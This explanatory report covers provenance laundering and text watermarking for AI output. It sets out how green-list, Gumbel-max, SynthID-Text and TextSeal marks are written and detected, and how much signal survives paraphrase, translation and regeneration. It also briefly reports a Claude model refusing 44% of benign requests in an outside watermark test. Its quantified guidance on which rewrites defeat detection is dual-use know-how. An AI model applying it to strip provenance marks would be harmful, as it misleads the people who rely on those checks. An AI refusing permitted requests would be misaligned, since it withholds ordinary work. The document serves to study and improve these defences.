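# Transformation as laundering in watermarks, datasets and distilled models

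## What does it mean to launder an artifact by transforming it?

Provenance is the account of where an artifact came from, who made it and under what terms, and the evidence for that account. The artifact may be a text, an image, a dataset or a trained AI model, all of which are easy to copy and alter. Laundering an artifact by transformation means altering it in a way that leaves it about as useful as before but destroys the evidence of its origin, so that nobody can tie it to its origin or terms any longer.

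Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay. The company behind the chatbot has hidden a watermark in the wording, a statistical signal that a detector with the right key can find. The student rewords each sentence, keeps the argument and hands the essay in. This weakens the signal, which lay in the choice of words. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of ways to establish where media come from, counts all text watermarks as vulnerable to paraphrase.

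Something similar can happen to a picture. An image generator may put a watermark in the pixels and a signed statement of origin in the file. A second generative model can then redraw the picture as a new file, with new pixels but nearly the same appearance. This process is known as regeneration. Young and colleagues cite research in which image editing by generative models broke watermarks designed to withstand ordinary distortion.

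Laundering a dataset may change only its packaging and label, leaving the content the same. Books3 was a collection of 196,640 books taken from a pirate library, and the rights holders had not given permission for reuse. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it nevertheless circulated under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the material.

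For models, the transformation is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. China's Commerce Ministry rejects the charges as groundless and calls distillation a neutral, commonly used technique, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A student model has its own name and its own weights (the numbers set during training), and it need not share any files with its teacher.

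All four cases involve something of value, some evidence that links it to a source, and a change that keeps the value but loses the evidence. The amount of value kept varies. Books3 lost none, while a paraphrase may lose some precision and a redrawn picture some detail. Distillation transfers only part of what the teacher can do. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that it cannot copy a whole model and mostly serves to produce training data. A report that some change "removes" a mark therefore means little unless one also knows how the change affected the quality of the result.

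### Four places where evidence of origin can sit

Which changes destroy the evidence depends largely on where the evidence sits.

| Place | Examples | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the content | A watermark in wording, pixels or sound | A change to the content itself |
| Attached to the content | A label, a licence, signed metadata | Copying the content without its file, or relabelling it |
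| In a record held elsewhere | A provider's log, a registry | A change so large that the copy no longer matches the entry |
| In a model's behaviour or weights | A planted or natural quirk, a bias left by marked training text | Further training that alters the behaviour or the weights |

Research on images, audio and video usually distinguishes three kinds of evidence: metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of how sighted and blind people deal with labels on AI-generated media, uses this division, as do Young and colleagues. A media fingerprint is a short code computed from a picture or recording, which an investigator looks up in a database. Nothing is added to the copy, so this evidence belongs with records held elsewhere. A model fingerprint is a feature of the weights or behaviour by which people can recognise a model or its descendants. The media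 categories don't cover this kind of evidence, but distillation requires it. A distilled student inherits neither the teacher's file nor its label, so any trace it carries must lie in what it learned.

Each place to store a record of origin has its own weakness. Signed metadata, such as a content credential under the C2PA industry standard, reveals tampering, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the signer's secret key. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes that signatures protect metadata against forgery in a way other methods did not, but that metadata is easily stripped, even by accident. A watermark survives plain copying but becomes harder to detect as the content changes. Nobody outside the provider can strip its log, but the log helps only those who can query it. A licence tag on a dataset is weaker than any of these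 because it usually carries no signature and anyone who reposts the data can replace it.

Regulators have responded by requiring more than one layer of marking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to the marking duties that took effect under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. They may add logs or media fingerprints, but these do not satisfy the Code on their own. Loose text, such as text copied from a chat window, cannot hold metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it.

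### Detection as a statistical test

Checking a signature gives a yes or a no, but a watermark detector has to run a hypothesis test, because an unmarked text can resemble a marked one by chance. The null hypothesis is that the text carries no watermark. The detector scores how well the text fits the secret key, and the p-value is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least that high. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, the detector rejects the null hypothesis and flags the text.

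That threshold sets the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly flags. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) uses the standard statistical terms, Type I error for a false flag and Type II error for a missed watermark. For a given test and text length, lowering the rate of one error raises the rate of the other.

*TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark for language-model text whose false-positive rate can be calculated exactly. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in an unmarked text adds a random amount to the score, 1 on average, so the total over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with shape T and scale 1. An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores 200 on average, and a detector that flags 200-token texts scoring above roughly 234 has a false-positive rate of 1%. Marked text scores higher on average, by a margin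 that grows with its entropy, meaning how open the model's choice of each next token was. When the model is nearly certain of every token, the watermark can hardly influence the choice, and the score barely rises.

Where no such curve is available, the detector can compare the fit to the true key with the fit to keys drawn at random, as in the randomization test of *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025). If hardly any random key fits as well, chance is a poor explanation for the match. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a suspect model. Its test collects text from the model, and the null hypothesis is that this text is independent of the dataset owner's secret key. If the model never learned from the marked data, directly or through another model, its text should match that key no better than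 any other key.

When some writers launder watermarked essays by paraphrasing them, a detector's flags become less reliable for everyone it flags, including people who wrote their own essays. Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 checks 10,000 unmarked essays and 500 marked ones, and catches 90% of the marked ones. It raises 450 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so a flagged essay carries the mark about four times in five. If the writers of the marked essays paraphrase them and the detector then catches only 20%, it raises 100 correct flags and the same 100 false ones. The false-positive rate hasn't changed, but a flagged essay now has only about a 50% chance of carrying the mark.

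The absence of a mark proves even less. A detector's failure to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, and even if it is true, a human may not have written the text. An unflagged text may come from a person or from another company's model, since the Code obliges each signatory to provide detection only for its own system. The text may also be too short (the Code exempts text under 200 tokens) or too predictable to hold a readable signal, or someone may have edited the signal away. Young and colleagues reach the same conclusion for media files. When checks of the metadata, watermark and database all find nothing, either something destroyed the evidence or there never was any. They expect most files to fall into this category until signed metadata becomes more common.

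One could test directly for machine origin instead of relying on a mark. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) frames this as a test between two sources, natural content and AI-generated content, with the false positive rate held below a small level such as 1%. As AI systems get better at imitating natural content, the two sources become harder to tell apart. The Code makes this kind of detection optional, on the ground that it was not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

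### Intent and effect

None of these tests measures why a mark is missing. People can weaken or remove evidence of origin without meaning to when they compress pictures to save space, take screenshots, crop, translate or tidy up prose. The Code treats such operations as typical processing and deals separately with malicious behaviour such as removal and regeneration attacks, and providers have to consider both. But the same technique can be used innocently or to hide an artifact's origin. The Code lists paraphrasing and translation cycles as typical processing, though the undergraduate uses them to launder the borrowed essay.

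Researchers' usage is just as mixed. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), which concerns evidence for courts, uses "laundering" for ordinary image compression and re-encoding by social platforms as well as for deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues instead define removal by its aim, which is to use an asset "without restrictions" or to spread uncertainty about its source.

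Published definitions of licence laundering describe its effect and don't require that anyone knew about it. Jewitt and colleagues define it as the stripping or replacement of the rights and obligations attached to an asset as it moves down a supply chain. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents a large collection of openly licensed text, describes it as redistribution of a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, typically by someone who does not hold the rights. The popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 illustrates how this may happen with little knowledge of the terms involved. It carries the permissive Apache-2.0 label, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine declare no licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators, and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. Jewitt and colleagues offer no evidence of a plan to hide this. They suggest that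 some application developers further down the chain may not realise upstream terms apply to them, or may assume that their own licence overrides those terms.

Intent may still matter in law. *Unsettled Law* (2024) raises the question of whether it should matter when someone changes a dataset's terms, and warns that sparse documentation lets parties escape liability by saying, truthfully, that they did not know better. "Laundering" is therefore best read as a description of what happened to the evidence. A claim about intent needs separate support, which usually comes from outside the artifact. In the distillation disputes, it came largely from usage records. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for what Anthropic judged to be distillation. The use of distillation does not by itself establish intent to launder, since Google distils its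 own larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series.

### Why the loss of origin concerns AI safety

One reason is that it is hard to hold the user responsible, or to tell the provider that its safeguards failed, if nobody can connect a fraudulent recording or a fabricated news report to the system that produced it.

Another is knowledge of what went into a model. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that licence labels on hosting sites were often looser than the datasets' creators intended. They say that when training data is poorly understood, test questions can leak into the training set and inflate a model's scores, and models can expose personal information or pick up unintended behaviours. Because training is expensive and largely irreversible, a developer who learns what was in the data only after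 training has few cheap remedies.

Safeguards may also be lost when a capability is transferred. Some model licences forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. Jewitt and colleagues found that nearly all the licensed applications built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, had dropped its licence category and kept no record of the prohibitions. Distillation makes the problem more serious, because the teacher's provider can monitor accounts and block misuse on its own service but not on a student that another company runs. Whether the student refuses dangerous requests depends on how its own developer trained it.

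## How is a watermark written into text, and how is it read?

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a raw score (a logit), then turns these scores into probabilities. The software running the model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Raschka's examples from *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, almost all the probability falls on "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is", while "overcast" and "gray" may be about equally likely after "The weather today is cold and". Seven such two-way choices in a few sentences about the weather allow 128 reasonable versions of the passage.

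A text watermark makes the random draws that choose each token depend on a secret key, without changing the trained model. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides such schemes into three components. A seed generator hashes the key together with the last few tokens, scrambling them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A sampling rule uses that number to pick the next token. A scoring function later measures how well a finished text fits the key. Since the seed depends only on the key and a few preceding tokens, the detector doesn't need the prompt or the model.

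### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the scheme that is easiest to follow. Before generating each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ (gamma).

Under a hard version of the rule, the model may use only green tokens. This makes the watermark easy to detect, because with γ = 0.5 an unmarked text of T tokens has only a 1 in 2^T chance of containing no red tokens. But the rule damages the writing where only one token fits. For example, "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", which the model can't use if it is red.

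The soft version adds a constant δ (delta) to the logits of the green tokens. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. A green list that held half the probability then holds about 88%. A single red token that held 99.9% still holds about 99.3%, so the model still almost always picks "Obama". The rule therefore changes the choice of token mostly where the model had several good options.

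To read the mark, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, g. An unmarked text should have about γT of them, and the z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In an unmarked text of 400 tokens with γ = 0.5, 200 tokens would be green on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. A text with 300 green tokens has 100 more than expected, so z = 10. An unmarked text would score that high less than once in 10²³ tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which here means more than 240 green tokens and gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

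That rate assumes each token is an independent draw, but repetition can make this false. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from a single draw. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once corrects for this.

### Gumbel-max and sampling without distortion

Favouring green tokens changes how often the model uses them, which can lower quality. Later schemes mostly avoid this with distortion-free sampling. A sampling rule is distortion-free if, averaged over all possible random seeds, it picks every token with exactly the probability the model gave it, though the choice may be completely fixed for any one key and context. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves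 are as good as random to the players, but someone who knows where in pi they started can recognise the game afterwards.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out a scheme of this kind at OpenAI in autumn 2022. He wrote in a 2026 blog post that he never published a paper on it (Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*), but *TextSeal* sets out the mathematics. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

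Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.6 and R = 0.5, while "grey" has p = 0.3 and R = 0.8. Then 0.5^(1/0.6) is about 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.3) is about 0.48, so "grey" is chosen even though the model gave "overcast" twice the probability. An absurd continuation such as "sugary", with p = 0.001, would need an R above 0.999 to be chosen instead.

This rule reproduces the model's own probabilities. Picking the largest R^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(R)/p. When R is uniformly random, −ln(R)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. If the rates of all such events add up to 1, the chance that a particular event happens first equals its rate p. The name Gumbel-max comes from an equivalent form of the rule, which adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability.

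The detector recomputes R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). A token with R = 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with R = 0.99 contributes 4.6. Since the sampling rule favours tokens with high R, marked text has more of the large contributions. Unmarked tokens contribute 1 on average, which gives the gamma distribution and the exact false-positive rates described earlier.

With one key, Gumbel-max always produces the same answer to the same prompt, and a passage that repeats its own wording can get stuck in a loop because the same few tokens lead to the same next token. A watermark that is distortion-free for each token can therefore still change the distribution of whole answers. Developers can prevent this by watermarking the next token only the first time a short context appears in an answer, and sampling normally whenever that context recurs.

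### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, keeps the keyed seed but leaves some ordinary randomness in the choice of token. In Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, the seed comes from the key and the previous four tokens. Several scoring functions, g₁, g₂ and so on, then each use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.

With three functions, the procedure runs as follows:

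1. The software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. A likely token may enter several times.
2. It pairs them off at random. In each pair the token with the higher g₁ score goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
3. The four winners meet in two matches under g₂, and the last two meet under g₃. The final winner becomes the next token.

The published experiments generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates per token, but the software can get the same effect by adjusting the probabilities round by round.

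With two candidates per match, the method is distortion-free for single tokens. Both candidates come from the same distribution and the seed favours neither on average, so the winner follows that distribution too. Larger matches strengthen the mark but lose this property, making rarer tokens appear too often. If the candidates are A, A and B, an unbiased choice would pick B 33% of the time, but B wins about 42% of such matches on average because the two copies of A share one score.

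The detector averages all the g scores across the text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. Each further round adds some evidence but also reduces the randomness left in the model's choice, so later rounds add less.

Dathathri and colleagues tested whether watermarking affects quality by sending a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked model. Over nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than passing an equivalence test. *TextSeal* ran such a test on its own distortion-free watermark. Across 6,000 paired answers in five languages, 79% of the comparisons were ties, and the results established equivalence to within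 five percentage points overall and in every language except Arabic, which narrowly missed that threshold. On programming benchmarks, the watermarked model scored one or two points lower, a gap no larger than the gaps from changing the random seed or the key.

Distortion-free schemes still reduce variety across answers. Under SynthID-Text, repeated answers to one prompt resemble each other somewhat more than they would without the watermark. Someone who asks for twenty ideas and picks the best might notice this, though a person who reads only one answer won't.

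### Why length and open choices matter

All three schemes detect a small, steady bias against a lot of random scatter. The total bias grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number. If three tokens in four are green and γ = 0.5, the z-score is 5 for 100 tokens and 10 for 400.

The size of the bias depends on entropy. When the next token has probability 1, all the candidates in a SynthID-Text tournament are the same token, and the token's expected score stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of rounds. When two tokens are equally likely, a single round raises the expected score to 0.625.

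For Gumbel-max, the average contribution of a chosen token to the score depends on the probability the model gave it. The average is 1 for a forced token (one with probability 1), the same as in unmarked text. It rises to 1.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens and about 2.08 for a choice among four. Suppose a 200-token answer contains 40 even two-way choices and 160 forced tokens. Its expected score is 220, below the threshold of roughly 234 that gives a 1% false-positive rate, so the detector misses such answers more often than not. For an 800-token answer with the same mixture, the expected score is 880 and the threshold is about 867, so the detector catches about two thirds of them.

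Kirchenbauer and colleagues derived a similar result for green lists. They measure how open a choice is by its spike entropy, the sum of p/(1 + cp) over all tokens, where c is a constant set by γ and δ. Spike entropy is lowest when one token has all the probability. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a 200-token text of the average entropy they observed is expected to contain at least 142 green tokens. If the model were certain of every token, the formula would give 100, the number expected by chance. In their test on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the texts averaged 159.5 green tokens and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, often because the model had reproduced a memorised human passage. It missed none of the texts in the top three quarters by spike entropy.

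This is why short answers, fixed facts and code are hard to mark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. Much of a computer program is just as constrained. But Aaronson expects most code to have plenty of entropy, since programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of terms in a sum. Anthropic, more cautiously, says code generally carries less of the mark than other writing, though comments are one place where the mark can act. The two positions are compatible, but neither source gives a measured detection rate for code.

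Better models may also leave less room for a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. So a detection rate measured on a small open model in 2023 or 2024 may not hold for the models people use now.

### Finding marked passages in a mixed document

Many documents contain only a few generated paragraphs. The rest of the text adds noise but no signal, so a detector that scores the whole document can miss the watermark. *TextSeal*, which researchers at Meta published in May 2026, aims to solve both this problem and the lack of variety in Gumbel-max's output.

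To vary its output, TextSeal uses two keys and picks one at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key was used for which token, so it scores every token under both and combines the results. An even split between the keys gives the most varied output but needs twice as much text to reach the same confidence as a single key. By default, TextSeal uses the second key for one token in ten, which keeps about 90% of the single-key z-score.

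The next step is to weight each token by entropy, a measure of how open the choice of that token was. A small auxiliary model estimates this from the text, and tokens at open positions then count up to ten times as much as tokens that were nearly forced. In one test, this weighting lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million. Estimating entropy with the full 27-billion-parameter generating model strengthened the result further but took about 35 times as much memory.

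To locate marked passages, the detector scores overlapping windows of different lengths, sets aside the highest-scoring one and searches the rest. Searching many windows makes a high score by chance more likely, so each window has to meet a stricter threshold. The researchers hid a block of 400 marked tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text. Scoring the whole document stopped working at around 4,000 tokens, even with a lenient threshold of 1%. The window search still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000 in a 12,000-token document, where the block made up 3.3% of the text. It also worked when the researchers split the block into two or three pieces within 8,000 tokens. Results got worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each, because pieces that short could barely meet the stricter threshold.

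On a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, the detector's false-positive rate never exceeded the one the researchers had set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught only 63.3% of marked answers to questions in five languages. These were ordinary short answers, averaging about 150 tokens.

*TextSeal* reports stronger detection than SynthID-Text at every level of output variety it tested. Dathathri and colleagues had earlier found SynthID-Text stronger than plain Gumbel-max, especially when the model was fairly certain of its next token. Each team thus found its own method ahead, and the comparisons differ in ways that matter. The Meta researchers ran SynthID-Text with 2 to 20 rounds, whereas the Nature paper generally used 30. They also read its mark with a standard z-test instead of the trained classifier that Google DeepMind proposes as an alternative. Their reasons are good ones for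 anyone who might accuse a writer on the strength of the result: the classifier guarantees no particular false-positive rate, and it did much worse on kinds of text outside its training data. But they also say they couldn't reproduce Google DeepMind's results with it. The comparison therefore shows that TextSeal does better under a test with known error rates, and leaves open how it would fare against Google's own detector. (The researchers also tested whether the mark passes into models trained on marked text, a separate use.)

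### Which providers mark their text, and who can check

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the text version of SynthID in May, and by October it was marking responses in the Gemini chatbot, the first large deployment its developers knew of. Google also released the code and, according to The Decoder, says the technique works on as few as three sentences. Reading Gemini's watermark requires Google's key as well as the code. Aaronson complains that Google has tightly restricted who can run detection, which made the watermark of little use to colleagues who wanted to check whether students were using AI to cheat.

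OpenAI had a working version of Aaronson's scheme before this. He says the company's leaders decided against deploying it, mainly because they feared customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor that didn't do it. That objection is weaker now that the EU's marking duty applies to everyone who sells there.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The first were Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide, because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Its announcement is frank about how much the mark can show:

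| What Claude did | What the mark can show |
|---|---|
| Wrote a long passage | Probable involvement, with more confidence as the passage gets longer |
| Proofread a person's text | Often nothing, since the few corrections offer little room for a mark |
| Heavily edited a person's text | Probable involvement, but no way to tell editing from writing |
| Translated a person's text | Probable involvement, since the model picked every word of the translation |
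| Wrote code | Little, except where names or comments leave a free choice |
| Wrote a few words or a fixed fact | Little or nothing |

The translation row matters most for anyone accused because of a watermark, since detection depends on where the words came from, not the ideas. If a person writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text will be marked even though the argument and evidence are their own. An essay that someone writes entirely in their own words from Claude's outline will be unmarked.

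Anthropic also says that neither the mark nor the key contains information about the user, their organisation or the conversation, and that a missing mark doesn't prove that a human wrote the text. The announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how much to trust a positive result.

Most of them can't run the test either. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed marks on models going back to Claude Opus 3, with the warning that some older ones may not mark reliably in every configuration. The detector was still in private preview, although Aaronson had taken the August announcement to mean that anyone would be able to check a text. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply for access, as could some companies that have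 to check their own output. A university can therefore apply, but a student contesting an accusation has no public tool to use.

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with a watermark named textGrain. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported that it would reach eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other methods, including SynthID-Text, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). By OpenAI's figures, the detector catches about 80% of unedited 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Researchers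 get access to the detector first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

More watermarks are likely to follow. Bergmann lists Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and IBM among the model developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the grace period for systems already on the EU market ended on 2 December 2026. But the public had no open detector for text from Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, the three largest deployments described here.

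An outsider without the key can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it is marked. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes such a test, run on Claude in September 2026, in which the model wrote a string of digits and then chose one of four fruits. Since the watermark's seed depends on the preceding tokens, a marked model's preference among the fruits should shift with the digits. A published version of the test found no shift on Fable 5.1 in ten configurations, although Anthropic says that model is marked. A redesigned version found a large shift on Fable and none on two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. An open model with no watermark also produced an equally large shift. When Anthropic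 later marked the two other Claude models, one of them developed a shift like Fable's, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. For now, anyone outside the preview has to rely largely on Anthropic's statement that Claude is marked.

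## What is left of a text watermark after paraphrase or translation?

A watermark in the choice of words is a small bias spread over the whole text, so a rewrite usually weakens it rather than removing it. In the earlier example, 300 of the text's 400 tokens were green, where chance alone would give about 200, and z was 10. If someone paraphrases that text at the same length and a fifth of the scored tokens keep their original bias, those 80 tokens are green three times in four, which gives 60. The other 320 are green half the time, which gives 160. The expected total is 220, so the expected z is (220 − 200) / 10 = 2.

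A detector that flags texts with z above 4 would catch only about 2% of such rewrites. A longer text can make up for the loss. In 1,600 tokens rewritten in the same way, the expected surplus is 80 and the standard deviation is 20, so the expected z is 4 and the detector catches about half the texts.

If a share s of the scored tokens keeps its bias, z falls to s times its old value, and the detector needs 1/s² times as much text to reach the original z. The unaltered text needs only 64 tokens to reach an expected z of 4. That rises to 1,600 when a fifth of the tokens keep their bias and 6,400 when a tenth do. Lowering the threshold reduces the amount of text needed but flags more unmarked texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, z has to exceed only about 2.33, which takes about 540 tokens when a fifth keep their bias. If no token keeps its bias, the detector can't find the watermark in a text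 of any length. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will.

The share of tokens that keep their bias is usually smaller than the share of words that stay the same. In the green-list scheme, the list for each token depends on the token before it, so both must survive for the bias to remain. In the published version of SynthID-Text, the seed depends on the four preceding tokens, so five in a row must survive. If a paraphrase kept each token with an independent chance of 80%, 64% of pairs would survive but only 33% of runs of five. At 50%, 25% of pairs and 3% of runs would survive. Real paraphrases often leave whole phrases alone, which helps longer runs survive. In *SAMark*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of most existing schemes to this dependence on context or position.

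OpenAI's figures for textGrain fit the pattern. Rijo reported that changing a quarter of the words lowers detection from about 80% for unedited 200-token passages to 17%. If the scores follow a bell curve and the false-positive rate is 1%, the average z fell from about 3.2 to about 1.4, a loss of more than half the signal. By the rule above, passages edited this heavily would have to be a little over 1,000 tokens long for the detector to catch about 80% of them again.

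Translation damages a watermark more than paraphrase does, since hardly any of the original tokens remain except names and numbers. Google says that translation can greatly reduce SynthID-Text's confidence, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Most researchers instead test back-translation, where the text is translated into another language and then back. Translating back restores some of the original wording, so these tests probably understate how much a one-way translation weakens a watermark in the wording.

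Kirchenbauer and colleagues examined rewriting in a second 2023 paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. *SemTrace* (2026), a paper about tracing the use of protected documents, summarizes the reliability studies of that period as showing that some evidence can survive moderate rewriting, by people or machines, when the detector has enough text. It also cites work from the same years in which repeated paraphrasing substantially weakened watermark detectors. The arithmetic predicts both findings, since they concern different values of s.

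### How much detection falls in comparative tests

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, built a common test platform called WaterPark and ran ten watermarks through twelve kinds of alteration, using three models and five collections of text. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, writing conclusions for academic papers. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

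| Scheme | Unaltered | Lighter paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase | Into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.3 | 66.7 | 48.5 | 22.2 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 23.2 |
| Gumbel-max | 99.6 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| One fixed green list (Unigram) | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.7 | 92.1 |
| SIR, a list based on the meaning of the preceding text | 97.8 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

The Unigram scheme uses the same green list throughout, so a changed word costs only its own contribution and leaves its neighbours alone. That explains most of its lead. The drawback is that a list which never changes is easier for outsiders to infer from a large sample of marked text. A scheme that takes its random numbers from a fixed keyed sequence, known as RDF, also did well: detection fell from 99.9% to 73.8% after the heavier paraphrase and to 97.8% after back-translation. (The paper's discussion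 says that back-translation hurt RDF more than paraphrase did, which contradicts its own table.)

A better detector can recover part of the loss without changing the watermark. When Liang and colleagues weighted each token by its entropy, as TextSeal does, detection of the ordinary green-list watermark after back-translation rose from 22% to 46%. Most of the alterations preserved the text's meaning, according to two automated measures.

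Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) also found back-translation harsher than paraphrase in *Signature vs. Substance*, a smaller study. They marked text from the small model OPT-1.3B with four schemes, using source passages of 50 to 500 words. They report AUC, the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The green list's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.80 after paraphrase and to 0.52 after back-translation through French. SIR's fell from 0.99 to 0.64 and 0.67, respectively. SIR was therefore the most resistant of the four schemes to back-translation here, but the least resistant of ten in WaterPark. AUC is also a poor guide to the reliability of accusations, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all human writers.

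Guo and colleagues also examined the style of the marked texts. SIR's output had a negative tone in 68% of cases, compared with 47% for the original texts, and text marked with a scheme called Unbiased had about twice as many adverbs. They counted the edits between each marked text and its original as well, but this is weak evidence of damage, since two unmarked answers from the same model would differ in wording too.

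The definition of removal can change the result completely. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested three schemes, each of which marked answers to 100 writing prompts. For Unigram, the average z-score was 8.43 in marked text and −0.52 in unmarked text. Back-translation left the marked average between 6.0 and 6.5, but the most damaging paraphrase lowered it to 0.93. The paper counts a mark as removed only if z falls below 0, so it reports that this paraphrase removed 23% of the marks. No working detector could use 0 as its threshold, because it would flag roughly a third of unmarked texts. The highest score after that paraphrase was 3.54, so a detector with the usual threshold of 4 would have missed all 100 texts.

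SynthID-Text shows the same problem. Its average score was 0.563 in marked text and 0.501 in unmarked text, and back-translation lowered the marked score to between 0.526 and 0.530. Slightly under half of the difference survived, enough for the average text to narrowly clear a 1% threshold. Ng and colleagues again count only scores below 0.5 as removal, which gives a removal rate of 2% to 3%. The third scheme hides an exact digital signature in the text so that anyone can check it, and every alteration they tried destroyed the signature in every text.

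Rewriting also degraded the text. For Unigram, the similarity in meaning between the marked text and its rewrite (1 would be identical) was about 0.95 after back-translation and 0.87 after the most damaging paraphrase. That paraphrase left almost no grammatical errors, while swapping in synonyms raised them from about 3 to 31 per text and removed far less of the mark. So a reader may notice synonym swapping but would have trouble noticing that a fluent paraphrase had lost some of the content. Attacks designed specifically to defeat watermarks now have reported evasion rates above 99% across several schemes.

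### Marks placed in the meaning of sentences

Paraphrase changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, so a watermark placed in the meaning could survive it. Most such schemes rely on a sentence embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a separate model computes from a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A scheme can treat each sentence's numbers as a point in space and use a secret key to divide the space into regions. The language model then writes several candidates for the next sentence, and the software keeps one that falls in the right region. A paraphrase moves the point a little but often leaves it in the same region.

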